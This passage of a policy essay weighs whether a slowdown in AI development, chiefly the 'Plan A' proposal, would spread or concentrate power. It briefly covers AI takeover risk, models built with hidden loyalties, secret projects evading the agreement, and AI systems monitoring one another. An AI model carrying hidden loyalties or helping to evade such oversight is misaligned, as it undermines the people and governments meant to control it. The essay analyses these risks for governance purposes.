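| Minerals | Stockpiles may last long enough | Shortages raise costs until new mines open |

Data centres on a country's own territory are an exception, because its government could shut them down or seize them however fast takeoff is. Europe would gain much less from this than the United States because it has so little of the world's AI computing power.

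Slow change is safer for countries without a frontier developer, but it would gradually reduce their leverage. China is already trying to copy ASML's machines. If the rest of the world economy tripled while the EU's did not grow, the EU's share would fall from 17% to about 6%, and developers would have much less reason to accept its terms. These countries would therefore do best to negotiate early, for instance by asking for long-term access to models in return for chip equipment or energy.

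The leading country has some reason to agree. Forethought points out that countries expecting to lose their independence might steal models, cut corners on safety or attack data centres. Sharing the benefits and making credible promises about sovereignty could make these reactions less likely. But such promises would be hard to believe if the leader was about to become strong enough to break them.

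### Signs of which side is gaining

How long the government takes to learn of an incident is one of the easiest signs to track. If the task force's reporting system works, delays should fall from months to days, including for models that companies use only internally. If officials keep learning of incidents months later, that would suggest companies still control what governments know.

A government would show real power if it blocked a major developer's release and kept it blocked despite the company's lobbying and lawsuits. Voluntary agreements are weaker evidence, because companies may accept them only while they have to give up little. Another sign of government power would be having evaluators who can test unreleased models without the developer's help.

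A government agency can switch suppliers when it dislikes one company's terms, as the Defence Department could in February, as long as several developers offer similar systems. Companies would be gaining power if agencies could no longer switch, or if a developer got a permanent role in writing the rules for its competitors.

Within governments, the most important sign is who receives any new powers. Emergency orders that expire unless the legislature renews them would spread control more widely than orders a president could extend alone. For countries without an AI developer, the best evidence would be whether their companies and armed forces get new models at the same time as their American counterparts, and whether a contract guarantees it.

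## Whether slowing AI development would spread power

If a fast takeoff helps whoever is ahead, a deliberate slowdown should spread power by giving rivals more time to catch up and legislatures more time to act. But somebody has to enforce it, and anyone who can stop others from building AI is also very powerful. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that measures against one AI risk can worsen another. Some risks are a reason to restrict access to the best models, while the danger of concentrated power is a reason to widen it.

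The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Plan A is written as a scenario, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors mean it as a recommendation. They think superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and they want to delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), they argue that the delay would reduce several dangers, including the concentration of AI power in a few countries and companies. They put the chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A at only 5% to 20%.

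### How Plan A would work

The plan begins around 2029 with an agreement between the United States and China to ban intelligence explosions. Other countries with large AI programmes or a role in making chips would join later. Each government would regulate its own companies and could check that the others were complying. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add at most about 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

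Under the plan Kokotajlo describes in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies would keep their customers' conversations private but publish everything about how they trained their models. He says this would spread power because competitors could copy the leader's methods and outsiders could check whether a company or a president had built a hidden loyalty into a model.

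Without an intelligence explosion or secret methods, companies in many countries would catch up with the leaders. Developers would keep improving their systems, mainly by adding chips, until the systems matched the best human experts in the mid-2030s. The developers would then pause while researchers worked on making more powerful systems safe.

The last part of the plan is meant to stop anyone from leaving the agreement and racing ahead. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. The plan's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

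If all this worked, computing power would be spread much more evenly between countries. Davidson cites the plan's figures in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The American share would fall from 80% before the agreement to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%.

Kokotajlo claims that power would be less concentrated than under the other plans his team considered, such as racing at full speed or sabotaging Chinese AI to protect an American lead. He doesn't claim that it would be less concentrated than it is today.

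### What would protect citizens

Life under Plan A would still change extremely fast. In the scenario, output is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. The plan delays superintelligence by ten years, but most people lose their bargaining power as workers several years before it arrives. Americans would elect a president only twice, in 2032 and 2036, between the agreement and the loss of that bargaining power.

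People would live on a "citizens' dividend", which the government would fund by selling permits for computing power and robots. The dividend would reach about $1 million a year for each American by 2035, but citizens would be in much the same weak position as those of an oil state.

Kokotajlo recognises this danger and proposes other protections. Everyone would have honest AI advisers, which could warn them if they were losing influence. Governments would restrict the use of AI for political persuasion. Auditing software could answer a narrow question about someone's private data, such as whether they were planning a terrorist attack, without showing officials anything else.

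Some of these tools could also help a dictator. Voters might demand that politicians answer questions under an AI lie detector, but a president could use the same device to find disloyal officials. Kokotajlo told the interviewer that public scrutiny of AI research would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator.

The slowdown would therefore give citizens about seven years to get the dividend and the other protections into law while governments and employers still needed many of those citizens.

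### Whether the scenario is too optimistic

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise its drafts, published his remaining objections in the essay "Selective Optimism". He argues that because the scenario is an optimistic forecast, it is hard to tell what its authors want from what they merely expect. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, agrees that this is a problem but thinks any scenario has to choose one path. The AI Futures Project says it wishes it had done better and points to a separate list of its assumptions.

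The governments in the scenario usually make good decisions. They ban the right research and share the proceeds. If these good decisions are a hope rather than a prediction, the plan shows how governments could spread power but gives little reason to think they would.

Ngo also thinks the plan focuses too much on the race with China and too little on politics within each country. A deal that leaders imposed from the top could help them consolidate power at home. Kokotajlo has since moved some way towards this view. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before inviting China to do the same, partly because slower American progress would also slow the Chinese companies that learn from it.

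Ngo's other main objection is that takeoff may not be fast. Ngo expects control of AI to become about as important over the next 10 to 20 years as control of the American or Chinese military is today. In that case, the plan would give governments sweeping new powers to prevent something that was not about to happen. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks this is the real disagreement between the plan's supporters and its critics. He would side with the critics if he were sure AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to the supporters if he were sure superintelligence was coming by 2030.

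### What would happen if the agreement failed

Davidson's main worry is that Plan A would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the agreement broke down. Companies would stop improving their software so quickly but would keep adding chips. The authors estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Davidson uses this to work out what would happen to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030:

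| Year the agreement fails | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | Less than a day |

The second figure is probably too short, because some experiments take a fixed amount of time however many chips a company has. But even the first would leave power badly concentrated. A project that started three weeks before its rivals would finish before they began, which meets Bostrom's simplest condition for a single winner. The project could also immediately use any published methods that regulators had banned.

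The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that it would work. A country might take days to detect a violation, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over. It might also decide not to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of striking back, whereas Plan A would require a country to strike first, knowing that it would lose its own data centres in response. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

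Davidson suggests limiting the number of chips first and letting software improve slowly. If this was a mistake, governments could allow more chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy existing ones. The drawbacks are that secret projects could steal better software more easily than they could build data centres, and that systems improved through software might be harder to make safe. He is unsure which approach is better.

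He also worries about China, which under Plan A would learn all the leading American methods and get much closer to the United States in computing power. If the agreement then collapsed and China won the race, he thinks the likely result would be a single dictator ruling the world. Kokotajlo replies that the United States would give up its lead in methods but keep its lead in chips, and that negotiators could adjust the terms. The changes that spread power between countries during the agreement could still help an authoritarian state dominate if the agreement failed.

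Even so, Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall. He thinks it would reduce the risk of AI systems taking over by much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination.

### How a slowdown could concentrate power

**Control of computing clusters.** Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that governments have usually committed the worst abuses of power, and that Plan A would give them the means to commit more. Officials could monitor traffic in data centres and shut down most of the computing power used for training. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the American government can already do much of this. It can look inside data centres, take over a company under the Defense Production Act and use export controls to block a model. Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see what officials can already see.

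This is only partly convincing, because a power officials can use routinely is different from one they have to fight for. When the government tried to punish Anthropic in early 2026, a judge blocked the attempt within weeks. In the discussion below the reply, a defender of the plan accepts that greater government involvement in AI is "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects governments to misuse it.

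However, the controls would not need to cover people's phones and personal computers for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all such devices in the world, and nobody could link that many together in secret.

**Protection for today's leading companies.** Plan A would limit the world's computing power and let companies trade permits for it. Whether this protected the leading companies would depend on who received the permits. Suppose the limit doubles every year and one company starts with 40% of the chips. If governments give out new permits in proportion to what each company already has, the company's share stays at 40%. If they sell all the new permits to other companies, its share falls to 20% after one year and 10% after two. In an open auction, the richest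 companies might buy most of the new permits.

Publishing research would help newcomers, but they would still need chips. The plan would also ban new releases of open-weight models, which now let people use advanced AI without a developer's permission. The plan's stated justification is that published training methods are easier to check for hidden loyalties than a finished model, and harder for criminals to misuse. That is a reasonable argument about safety, but a small country or company can do much more with a finished model than with instructions it can't afford to follow.

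Krier also objects that companies will invent less if they have to publish everything. The authors regard this as an advantage, because nobody can undo the discovery of a dangerous method. They expect AI companies to earn much less, at least at first, than they would in a race, but still to gain more than anyone else from the new economy.

In a race, a company that secretly breaks the rules still has competitors close behind, but it has none if everyone else has paused. According to the paper, a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with legal projects. That is plausible while the legal projects are still advancing, but during a long pause even a slow secret project could eventually get ahead.

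Keeping research secret to slow it down could concentrate power further. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, one commenter proposed that researchers share advanced knowledge only with people with security clearance, and that Chinese and American officials watch each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then know about any very efficient new method and could use it without telling each other. Publishing research gives everyone a better chance of catching up, but secret projects could use the published methods too.

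**Two governments could decide for the rest.** The United States and China would negotiate the original terms, and their power to destroy each other's computers would give them far more influence than anyone else. They would also have good reason to keep the parts of the plan that restrained their rivals and drop those that restrained themselves. For example, they could agree to limit everyone's chips but keep the details of their own AI systems secret.

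The authors reply that Plan A has no central planner and that more countries would have advanced AI than in a race. This would be true if the agreement worked as written. But Davidson points out that a third power would complicate the threat to destroy data centres. If the United States could reach only some of Europe's data centres and China only the others, neither could stop a European project alone, and each would have to trust its main rival to help.

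Buterin thinks people pay too little attention to how some kinds of pause concentrate power more than others. Under Plan A, a few governments could shut down advanced computing for everyone, including themselves. He considers this much better than a system that would let them cut off their enemies and exempt themselves.

### Measures that depend less on speed

Other ways of spreading power could help even without a slowdown, but most would have to be in place before a fast takeoff began.

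| Measure | In a slow takeoff | In a fast takeoff | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing access to the best systems | Works, and governments can improve the rules over time | Works only if developers share new systems within weeks | Before AI automates AI research |
| Several projects instead of one | Works, because new projects have time to catch up | Only projects already near the frontier can help | Years before takeoff, to allow time to build |
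| Spreading ownership | Protects incomes and gives people some influence | Protects incomes if people already own shares | Before AI companies gain most of their value |
| Agreements made in advance | Works if countries keep renewing them | Works only if enforcement is very quick | Before anyone knows who will win |

Developers could share access by releasing models soon after they start using them internally. Kokotajlo's team also suggests making companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers. The rule would cut this to 4 million, which would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent one. However, the Centre for Future Generations notes that open-weight models, which help prevent concentration of power, require better defences against misuse. Those defences may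 be weakest against biological weapons, since Kokotajlo thinks a single terrorist with a good enough pathogen could do enormous damage.

Several projects could check each other's work. In Plan A, AI systems from different companies monitor one another, which would be impossible if one organisation had built them all. A single project might be more secure, but anyone who took control of it would control all the most advanced AI.

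Several projects would also mean more chances for one to break the rules. Suppose each has a 2% chance every year of secretly starting an intelligence explosion. Over ten years, the chance that at least one does is 33% with two projects and 87% with ten. More projects therefore spread power safely only if they are good at detecting each other's violations. In a fast takeoff without any agreement, the main benefit of a second or third project is that the leader has a rival.

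*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that middle-sized countries start a joint project. It argues that such a partnership could build frontier models and is essential for its members' sovereignty. By its figures, however, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%, so all other countries combined would have less than a seventh as much as the United States. The partners might keep up in a slow takeoff by copying the leaders' methods, but in a fast one they would probably fall behind unless they had built far more data centres first.

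AI companies have proposed ways to spread ownership. OpenAI suggested a national fund that would give every American a stake in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, according to Quartz. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that Anthropic proposed giving people investment accounts now, but making payments similar to a basic income only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels.

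These proposals would give people much more if the fund bought shares before they rose in value. If a fund spent $1 trillion on shares for 340 million Americans, each person's stake would be worth about $3,000. If the shares then rose 20-fold, it would be worth about $59,000. A fund that spent the same amount after the rise would still give each person only $3,000. Waiting for mass unemployment is risky because shares may already have risen by then. A national fund would also do nothing for people in other countries, and Yelizarova argues in *The Missing Institution* for planning a global dividend now.

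Governments could also agree to share power before anyone knows who will win. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people can't leave every problem to more advanced AI, because some opportunities will have passed by the time it exists. They recommend starting early on measures such as limits on concentration of power, rules for claiming resources in space, and AI tools that help people make better decisions.

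Governments can more easily agree to share power when they don't know who would win the race. Suppose two governments each value total victory at 100, defeat at 0 and an equal share of power at 80, because half of a vastly richer world would give them most of what they want. While each has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 50 to both, so they would rather share. Once one has more than an 80% chance of winning, it would rather race. In Sytsma's simulations, acting early also worked better than acting more strongly later.

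Countries that disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive could still agree on what would justify a slowdown. Buterin suggests choosing warning signs in advance, such as unemployment above 25%. Both sides could accept such a condition, since people who expect slow progress think it will never be met and people who expect a fast takeoff think it will. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that governments would keep their word, since AI developers have already passed many supposed red lines with little reaction.

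Unemployment would also be a poor warning sign in a fast takeoff, because a company could automate its own research long before its AI replaced a quarter of all workers. A better sign would be the share of a developer's research that AI does without close supervision, which Anthropic put at 26% in August 2026. Governments could agree now on what to do if that share reached 50% at any company, provided independent auditors could measure it.
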